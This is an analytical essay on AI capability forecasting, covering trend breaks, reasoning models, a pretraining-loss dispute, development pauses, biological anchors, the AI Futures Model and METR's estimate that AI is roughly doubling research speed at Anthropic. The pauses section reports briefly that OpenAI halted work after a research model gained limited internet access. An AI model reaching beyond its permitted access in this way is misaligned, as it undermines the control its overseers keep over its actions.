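Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The date that gave the smallest squared errors was 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it.

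Two joined lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch also used two standard criteria that penalise a model for extra parameters. The two-line model scored better on both. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the two-line model scored better about 90% of the time on one criterion and 80% on the other. But the 90% ranges from resampling were wide, from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the size of the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

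That analysis did not consider smooth curves, in which growth accelerates continuously without a break at any particular date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. To imitate real forecasting, Epoch fitted each curve to the data up to some date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three of four measures (the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others.

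Several accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, though, so the data support a speed-up much more firmly than they support any account of what follows it. A steady new rate and a rate that keeps rising lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

### The case for reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Companies train such models largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. In an April 2026 analysis, it found both an immediate jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

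The clearest evidence about the cause of the 2024 acceleration is a comparison of two OpenAI models in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), based on OpenAI's data. GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well after pretraining, the first stage of training, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Most of that 22-point gain must come from something after pretraining, and Lorica credits much of it to reinforcement learning.

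The fourth measure in Epoch's April analysis, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on this setting. The lack of acceleration therefore fits the explanation, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. Epoch also notes that longer computation at answering time, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other, so the data cannot separate their effects.

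The trend may have changed too early for reasoning models to explain it. In *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant resampled METR's data and got a median break date in late April 2024, four months before o1-preview was released, with 95% of the estimates before mid-May. One commenter suggested that reinforcement learning was already improving models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet before anyone trained them to reason at length.

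The fitting method may account for some of the gap. If scores jump and then climb more steeply, a fit that requires the two trend lines to meet will place the meeting point before the jump. Lines with slopes of 6 and 14 points a year diverge by 8 points a year, so a jump of two to four points in September 2024 would put the meeting point three to six months earlier, between March and June. An early break date is therefore compatible with a cause that arrived in September.

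nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, gave another reason for care late in 2026. On this reading, the 2024 break belonged to OpenAI alone, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also about twofold. Each company would then have had one speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning at different times, and a chart of the best model from any company would turn them into what looks like a general law. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot settle whether the later speed-up had this cause or came from AI's help with research, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

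### What forecasters could know in early 2025

Epoch's scores were still only weak evidence for a break at the end of 2024. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the record rose by less than two points over the next 13 months before climbing quickly to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. But growth from GPT-4's score at the old rate of 8.3 points a year would have taken the record to 140.5 by then, which is within o1's confidence interval of 139.9 to 143.8. A lull followed by a catch-up therefore explained the scores about as well as a lasting acceleration did.

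By November 2025, it was possible to tell the two explanations apart. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, while the old rate implied 148.2, which was below the lower end of the model's interval. The change took a year and a half to distinguish from noise, and the evidence came from models that did not exist when people made their forecasts.

METR's own first hint of a faster trend rested on six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, another LessWrong post, also made a good argument that the speed-up would end. The commenter noted that companies had started with little reinforcement learning and were quickly raising it to the scale of pretraining. Once reinforcement learning caught up, it could grow only as fast as their total computing power. The trend would then return to its old slope, less than a year ahead of where it would otherwise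 have been.

Many forecasters responded by splitting the difference. Todd was one of them, and *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the resulting forecasts with what happened. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

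Todd traces part of the error to misunderstanding the scale. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects the next step to add only two percentage points will therefore guess far too low. The rest of the error came from betting halfway between the trends and giving too little weight to further acceleration.

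How far off that bet could be depends on how one averages the two trends. A doubling time of 5.5 months, halfway between seven and four, gives 21-fold growth over 24 months. Averaging the number of doublings instead gives 26-fold growth, which is proportionally as far from the slower trend's 11-fold growth as from the faster trend's 64-fold growth. If the faster trend then continues, growth reaches 26-fold in month 19 instead of month 24. An error of five months is tolerable in a two-year forecast, but the error grows in proportion to the length of the forecast.

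A middle estimate, here 26-fold growth, is also misleading when the uncertainty is between two distinct trends, because neither trend leads to it. A forecaster who thought the trends equally likely should have put half the probability around 11-fold growth and half around 64-fold. A narrow range around 26 would have been wrong on either trend, and anyone planning from it would have prepared for an unlikely outcome.

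### How often technologies jump

Forecasters can also judge a possible break by how common breaks are. The research group AI Impacts studied this for past technologies and published its main results in 2020. It collected 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest structures, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the explosive power of weapons per unit of weight. It counted a new record as a discontinuity if the record represented at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

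Ten events clearly produced a jump equal to more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945. About a third of the trends contained such a jump, but because the records covered long periods, the jumps averaged only about one per thousand years of trend.

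AI Impacts had looked for trends that people suspected had jumped, so the share with jumps is more of an upper limit than an estimate for a typical technology. The results also depend on the measure used. Early nuclear bombs were a huge leap in energy per kilogram, but they cost so much that the leap in energy per dollar was much smaller.

The count of jumps is of little use for judging events like those of 2024. A jump of two to four ECI points equals three to six months of progress at the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, far less than ten years. The change in slope mattered more in 2024, and the count does not cover changes in slope. The base rate is a reason to doubt forecasts in which AI gains a century of progress overnight, but not a reason to assume that growth rates stay constant.

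### The pretraining-loss dispute

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data that suggested another break. The measure was pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next one. Doing this for each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text gives

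loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on internal code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 24 November 2026) fitted two line segments to the results, much as Epoch had done for the ECI. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Equivalently, the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the right token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. The 7.1 ratio is uncertain, and other ways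 of fitting the trend put it between four and ten.

Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site, summarises a METR research note on this mismatch, published on 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich. METR suggests that models also differ in how well they use additional output, meaning the tokens they produce while working on a problem. Both indices let models produce as much output as is useful. A company could therefore raise its scores for years by improving this skill while loss barely moved, and later lower its loss without an equal speed-up in its scores. METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a format that gets less review than its reports.

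OpenAI's history is consistent with this. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, and began to improve with GPT-5.3. Over the same period, the ECI score of OpenAI's best model rose from 125.8 to 152.0, and most of that rise came from o1-preview onwards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the same pattern at Anthropic, where large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capabilities but left loss almost unchanged.

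The fall in loss may not mark a lasting change. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research in a few months. That would make the fall a one-off catch-up, like the one people wrongly suspected in 2024. Anthropic's figures lend this explanation some support. According to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less marked, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

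The way progress was measured might also explain part of the curve's shape. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict one at a time, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the earlier progress and make the recent fall look steeper by comparison. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

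For now, the loss data do not justify steepening a forecast of capabilities, because loss did not reflect most of the capability gains of 2024 and 2025, and the indices measure capability more directly. But the break could still matter. Raschka describes pretraining as the foundation for later stages of training, so gains from better pretraining could take some months to appear in test scores. If the ECI is still following its old trend in mid-2027, that will favour METR's hypothesis or gw's. However, the 2024 break took a year and a half to confirm, and a forecaster who waits that long for certainty will again be late in updating the forecast.

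The dispute matters in practice because Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan objects that such a limit would miss reinforcement learning. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea with reservations and warns that companies could game it. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so could stay within the limit. Such tricks would also make loss unreliable as a measure for forecasters.

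### Pauses

Companies also deliberately paused some AI development in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the company's next model.

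Both pauses affect the trend's level, so even a complete halt would delay later dates by no more than its own length. If all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for those 11 days, its time horizon would afterwards have been about 7% shorter than otherwise, given METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. A complete six-week stop at Anthropic would make its horizon about 23% shorter. METR's confidence interval for GPT-5 alone spanned a factor of four, so neither pause would be visible on the chart even if it had stopped all progress.

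The expected effect is much smaller than that. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

A number this small is plausible because a large training run is only one input to progress. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its staff can test ideas with existing models and use the chips reserved for the run for other experiments. Pretraining can draw on what they learn when it starts in January, so the resulting model may be better than one begun in November. The delay also affects only one company, so it would not change the date at all if a competitor were going to reach the dangerous capabilities first.

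Estimates for other measures show that the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on what it restricts. Anthropic has also promised not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it, a promise that Häggström (2026) quotes and ridicules in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using the AI Futures Project's latest model. In the simulations, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126.

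These delays are longer than a single wait because researchers have to do without their best tool each time a new model is held back. They are still modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Restricting research itself would cause a much longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that moving computing power away from capabilities research from January 2027, under a 15% cap, would delay a runaway acceleration by roughly a year. In their example of a company's spending before any cap, capabilities research takes 64%.

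| Measure | Estimated delay | Delay to what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic starts pretraining at least six weeks late | 2 to 3 days (median) | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait before using each new model for research | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | about a year | Runaway acceleration |

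All four estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland also argues that many years of slowdown are needed, and a very small estimate for a voluntary delay supports that position.

A count of days also leaves out the purpose of the delay, which Amodei said was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of that work could lower the risk from the next model even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same date. The count also leaves out how the delay affects other people's decisions. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and one company's example might make such a law more likely. Competitors might instead use the six weeks to catch up and then push Anthropic to move faster. Nobody can check the estimate against events, because we can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had started on time.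 Its credibility depends on whether the model behind it correctly represents the causes of AI progress.

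## From biological anchors to the AI Futures Model: forecasting from causes

The AI Futures Project uses a model of what causes AI progress to estimate how far a pause would delay dangerous capabilities. A trend line cannot supply such estimates because it does not include chips, researchers or training runs that a forecaster could remove. A causal forecast projects each input separately and then works out what they produce together. It can also account for AI systems now doing part of the research behind their successors, which a fitted line leaves out. However, the forecaster has to choose values for many quantities that nobody has measured well.

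### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, posted the best-known early forecast of this kind in September 2020. It was a draft report of more than 200 pages on when transformative AI would arrive. *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's explainer on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes transformative AI as AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

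Cotra compared the computation needed to train such a system with the computation that developers could afford. The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Cotra expected the affordable amount to grow as chips got cheaper and companies spent more, and expected better algorithms to reduce the amount needed. Transformative AI would become feasible once developers could afford the computation it required.

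Nobody knew the requirement, so Cotra took a set of guesses, the "anchors", from biology:

| Anchor | Basis for the guess |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood |
| Neural network | Training a network about as powerful as a brain, on tasks that give feedback after seconds, after hours to weeks, or after years |
| Genome | Training a network with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes |
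| Evolution | All the computation that animal brains have performed over evolutionary history |

As Epoch AI explains, Cotra divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low. Cotra later summarised the result as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040.

The anchors drew most of the criticism. The amount of computation in a brain is weak evidence about how much an engineer's design would need, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered the whole method unsound. He expected a new approach to change AI much as aviation changed between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when many people could. A steady rate of "algorithmic progress" would not capture such a change.

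Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, concludes that the anchors mattered less than the critics thought. The very high and very low ones roughly cancel out, and keeping only the anchor for a brain-like network with feedback after hours or days barely changes the estimates. The larger error was in the growth rate of effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model used similar growth assumptions, which John Crox compared with real data in 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

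To see how that error affects the date, suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP, a trillion times GPT-3's training run. Closing the gap takes 12/log₁₀ 3.6, or about 21.6 years, at 3.6-fold growth a year, and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold growth. By comparison, an anchor that is ten times too high adds less than two years even at the slower rate.

Most of the shortfall came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved about threefold a year. The estimate relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved about every 16 months. That is equivalent to 68% growth a year, which was already too slow, and Cotra lowered it further because progress seemed likely to be slower on a broad goal than on a narrow benchmark. Cotra acknowledged spending less time on this part than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist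 objected at the time that such an elaborate model could depend on one or two loosely guessed numbers. That was right, although nostalgebraist was thinking mainly of the growth of computing power.

With Crox's growth rates, the median in Davidson's version moves from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was nearly right. But 2030 only matches other people's forecasts, and nobody can check whether any anchor was close to the true requirement until someone builds transformative AI.

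### How the AI Futures Model works

Davidson's main addition to the model was AI's own contribution to AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. That contribution is central to the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The model simulates a cycle:

1. More effective compute produces more capable AI systems.
2. More capable systems do more of a company's coding, so its staff can set up experiments faster.
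3. They also improve its research taste, which is skill at choosing which experiments to run. By the forecasters' estimates, a top researcher gets about four times as much out of the same experiments as a median one.
4. The experiments lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute again.

Two things slow the cycle. Experiments need chips as well as code, so a company with unlimited programmers would still have to wait for results. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress accelerates only if AI adds to research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

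Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simpler calculation that shows how much these limits matter. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale their growth rates add up. Suppose that software normally supplies half of the growth. For total growth to double while training compute grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast. If software normally supplies two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

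rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the rate takes nine times the labour (√9 = 3), and multiplying it by 2.5 takes about six times. An AI that doubles a company's overall progress must therefore do far more than double the output of its researchers.

The forecasters predict when AI will reach certain milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI so useful for research as a whole that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

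These definitions describe choices that companies are unlikely to face, such as whether Anthropic would give up AI in exchange for the world's best researchers. People may therefore disagree about the year in which a milestone was reached, even after the fact. Since August the forecasts have also been explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a delay caused by a law or a voluntary pause would not prove them wrong.

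### The April and August revisions

In the first version of the model, the forecasters chose the METR time horizon they thought an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculated when AI would reach it. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their dates more than a year earlier, mainly because agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. They adopted METR's new task suite, added the latest models, and shortened their estimate of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

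Data prompted the change in doubling time, but the change in the requirement was based on a judgement about one model. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new doubling time.

The medians for the Automated Coder moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
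| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, stopped relying on the time horizon alone. They were no longer sure which horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagreed about how much the doubling time would shrink as AI improved, which greatly affects the forecast. If the 80% horizon doubled every four months from METR's figure of about three hours in May 2026, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2029. Kokotajlo's April median was about a year earlier.

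Their preferred replacement was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the forecasters extrapolate the excess over 1. If U is today's uplift, d the doubling time of the excess, and 20 the uplift that they associate with an Automated Coder, the wait is

t = d × log₂(19/(U − 1))

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Other values in the evidence that Kokotajlo considered give quite different dates:

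| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the excess | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from Anthropic's staff surveys, adjusted) | November 2027 |
| 4 (Anthropic's April staff survey) | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.2 (upper end of a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |

METR believes that its study underestimated the uplift, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that required them to sometimes work without it. The survey figure is probably too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold acceleration of labour very unlikely. METR (2026) had already judged in May that a survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

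Other evidence on uplift was equally hard to interpret. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024, and used standard economic models to derive an uplift of more than 2 for researchers from coding agents alone. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. METR (2026) surveyed people about how AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. The excess over 1 had more than tripled in a year, but respondents expected it to grow by only half in the next, whereas the AI Futures Project extrapolated steady exponential growth.

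The August post also introduced a method based on AI companies' revenue. The forecasters were encouraged that all three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they chose the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been biased towards their existing views, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the parameters.

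Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model and data, which left room for very different forecasts of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's central 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Most of the difference comes from judgement about parameters and what the model might be missing.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

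METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only statistical error under one analysis method. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make part of the measured speed-up an artefact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were nearer 1.3 or 3.

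METR also tried to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

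The public cannot check most of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The redactions include the reasons for the 80% estimate and the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld information that could help other developers. According to METR, much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. AECI is the part that Anthropic allowed METR to show, so the published case may be weaker than the one METR's researchers saw, but outsiders cannot verify that.

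The estimate matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if plausibly due to AI. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already passed an early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the doubling threshold.

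### How a twofold speed-up becomes 1.7

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is 1 + (0.8 × 0.9), or 1.72. Starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8, or 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 if the effects of AI and the other causes multiply rather than add.

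The choice of formula matters much less than METR's uncertainty. With the same 80% share and simple addition, AI's contribution would be 1.24 if the total speed-up were 1.3, 1.32 if it were 1.4 (the all-developer estimate), and 2.6 if it were 3. The 80% share is also a guess. If AI accounted for only half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, its contribution would be 1.45.

A 1.7-fold speed-up of progress is far more than a 1.7-fold increase in researchers' output. On Cotra's assumptions, making researchers 1.7 times as productive speeds up software progress by √1.7, or about 1.3, and total progress by only 15% to 20%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had in fact privately estimated a labour uplift of 1.7, and expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive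 self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.)

Cotra estimates that doubling Anthropic's progress would now take a labour uplift of about 10, a little above the six to nine in the earlier calculation, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 from internal models, a match Cotra finds striking. But a tenfold uplift is hard to believe for anyone who, like Redwood Research, had recently thought fourfold very unlikely. Such a sceptic could reasonably conclude that AI must contribute less to progress than METR estimated.

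### The November forecasts

In August, Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive in the project, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold or more by November. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. After METR's report, everyone who wrote the November post expected that milestone in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change.

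Since their own model had just failed, Lifland and colleagues also tried simpler extrapolations:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each extra ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
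| Extend staff members' own reports of labour uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's small model of AI-driven research, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

In the last method, the forecasters run the model many times with parameters drawn at random from their distributions, and keep only the runs that match METR's data. This gives the earliest median in the table because AI usually starts with better research taste in these runs, about that of a median human researcher by September 2026, and because it then speeds up research further as it improves. The median moved later when the forecasters also required AI's speed-up to have been 1.2-fold in May, evidently because the speed-up had grown more slowly between May and November than in most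 of the runs that matched only the November figure.

Filtering makes a forecast depend on the least reliable part of a distribution. Fewer than 40 of every 1,000 runs drawn from Kokotajlo's August estimates had a speed-up of 1.7 or more. Those runs combine parameter values that Kokotajlo considered unlikely, and people who set a range by judgement usually think hardest about its middle. We also can't learn anything from the result about futures that the model cannot represent.

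The other methods provide only partly independent support, because most of them start from Anthropic's data or from METR's interpretation of it. An error in either would shift those methods' dates in the same direction. Several methods also leave out further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late if that acceleration occurs. The labour uplift method depends least on METR's report, and it gives the latest date.

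### Explaining the miss

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error in both the model's parameter values and its structure, but reached no strong conclusion. One clue is the AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, in the surviving runs. In August the forecasters were not using taste to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, although Halstead noted early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI was already choosing experiments about as well as an ordinary researcher, it would have been contributing much more than its coding speed alone suggested.

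The inputs may also have been out of date. Halstead warned in August that the data series behind the model dated from the previous December and did not properly allow for rumoured gains in pretraining. If those gains caused much of the year's acceleration, the model was wrong about ordinary progress rather than feedback from AI, and 1.7 is too high an estimate of AI's contribution.

METR's estimate might be too high. Someone who fully accepted Kokotajlo's August distribution would have started with odds of at least 24 to 1 against a speed-up of 1.7 or more. To bring those odds to even, METR's report would have to be at least 24 times as likely if the speed-up were that large as if it were smaller. It seems unlikely that the report is such strong evidence, since METR itself would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3. Anyone who adopts 1.7 outright must therefore also think the August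 distribution was badly wrong.

There were reasons to think so before November. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people found METR's result surprising, and argued that anyone who changed their view a lot because of it had failed to take the companies' earlier statements seriously. That is a fair criticism of the August forecast, but Anthropic's statements are not independent evidence, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

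### A jump or a faster trend

The most important alternative explanation is that Anthropic's progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could defend this view, placing the jump at Claude Mythos. A single gain equal to a year of normal progress doubles the measured rate over the twelve months that contain it, and the rate then falls back. A forecaster who mistook that jump for a lasting increase in the rate would predict twice as much progress for 2027 as would occur.

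The internal models are the main public evidence against a single jump. When the latest ones are added, the estimated speed-up due to all causes rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9, and Mowshowitz thinks they rule the jump out. But these are only a few data points from one company's version of one index. They also cannot show whether AI caused the continued growth, a question that depends on the redacted evidence.

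In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the AI Futures Project's revision but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. Small differences in how fast progress accelerates lead to large differences in dates, so a plan is equally fragile whether it depends on the milestone coming in 2027 or on it not coming that year.

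The history of revisions is another reason for caution. Lifland's median first moved later, from 2030 in the project's 2025 forecasts (for a slightly harder coding milestone) to early 2032 at the start of 2026 (for the Automated Coder). The dates then moved earlier three times between January and November. Within about a year, they have shifted by two years or more, which is longer than the wait the November forecast predicts.

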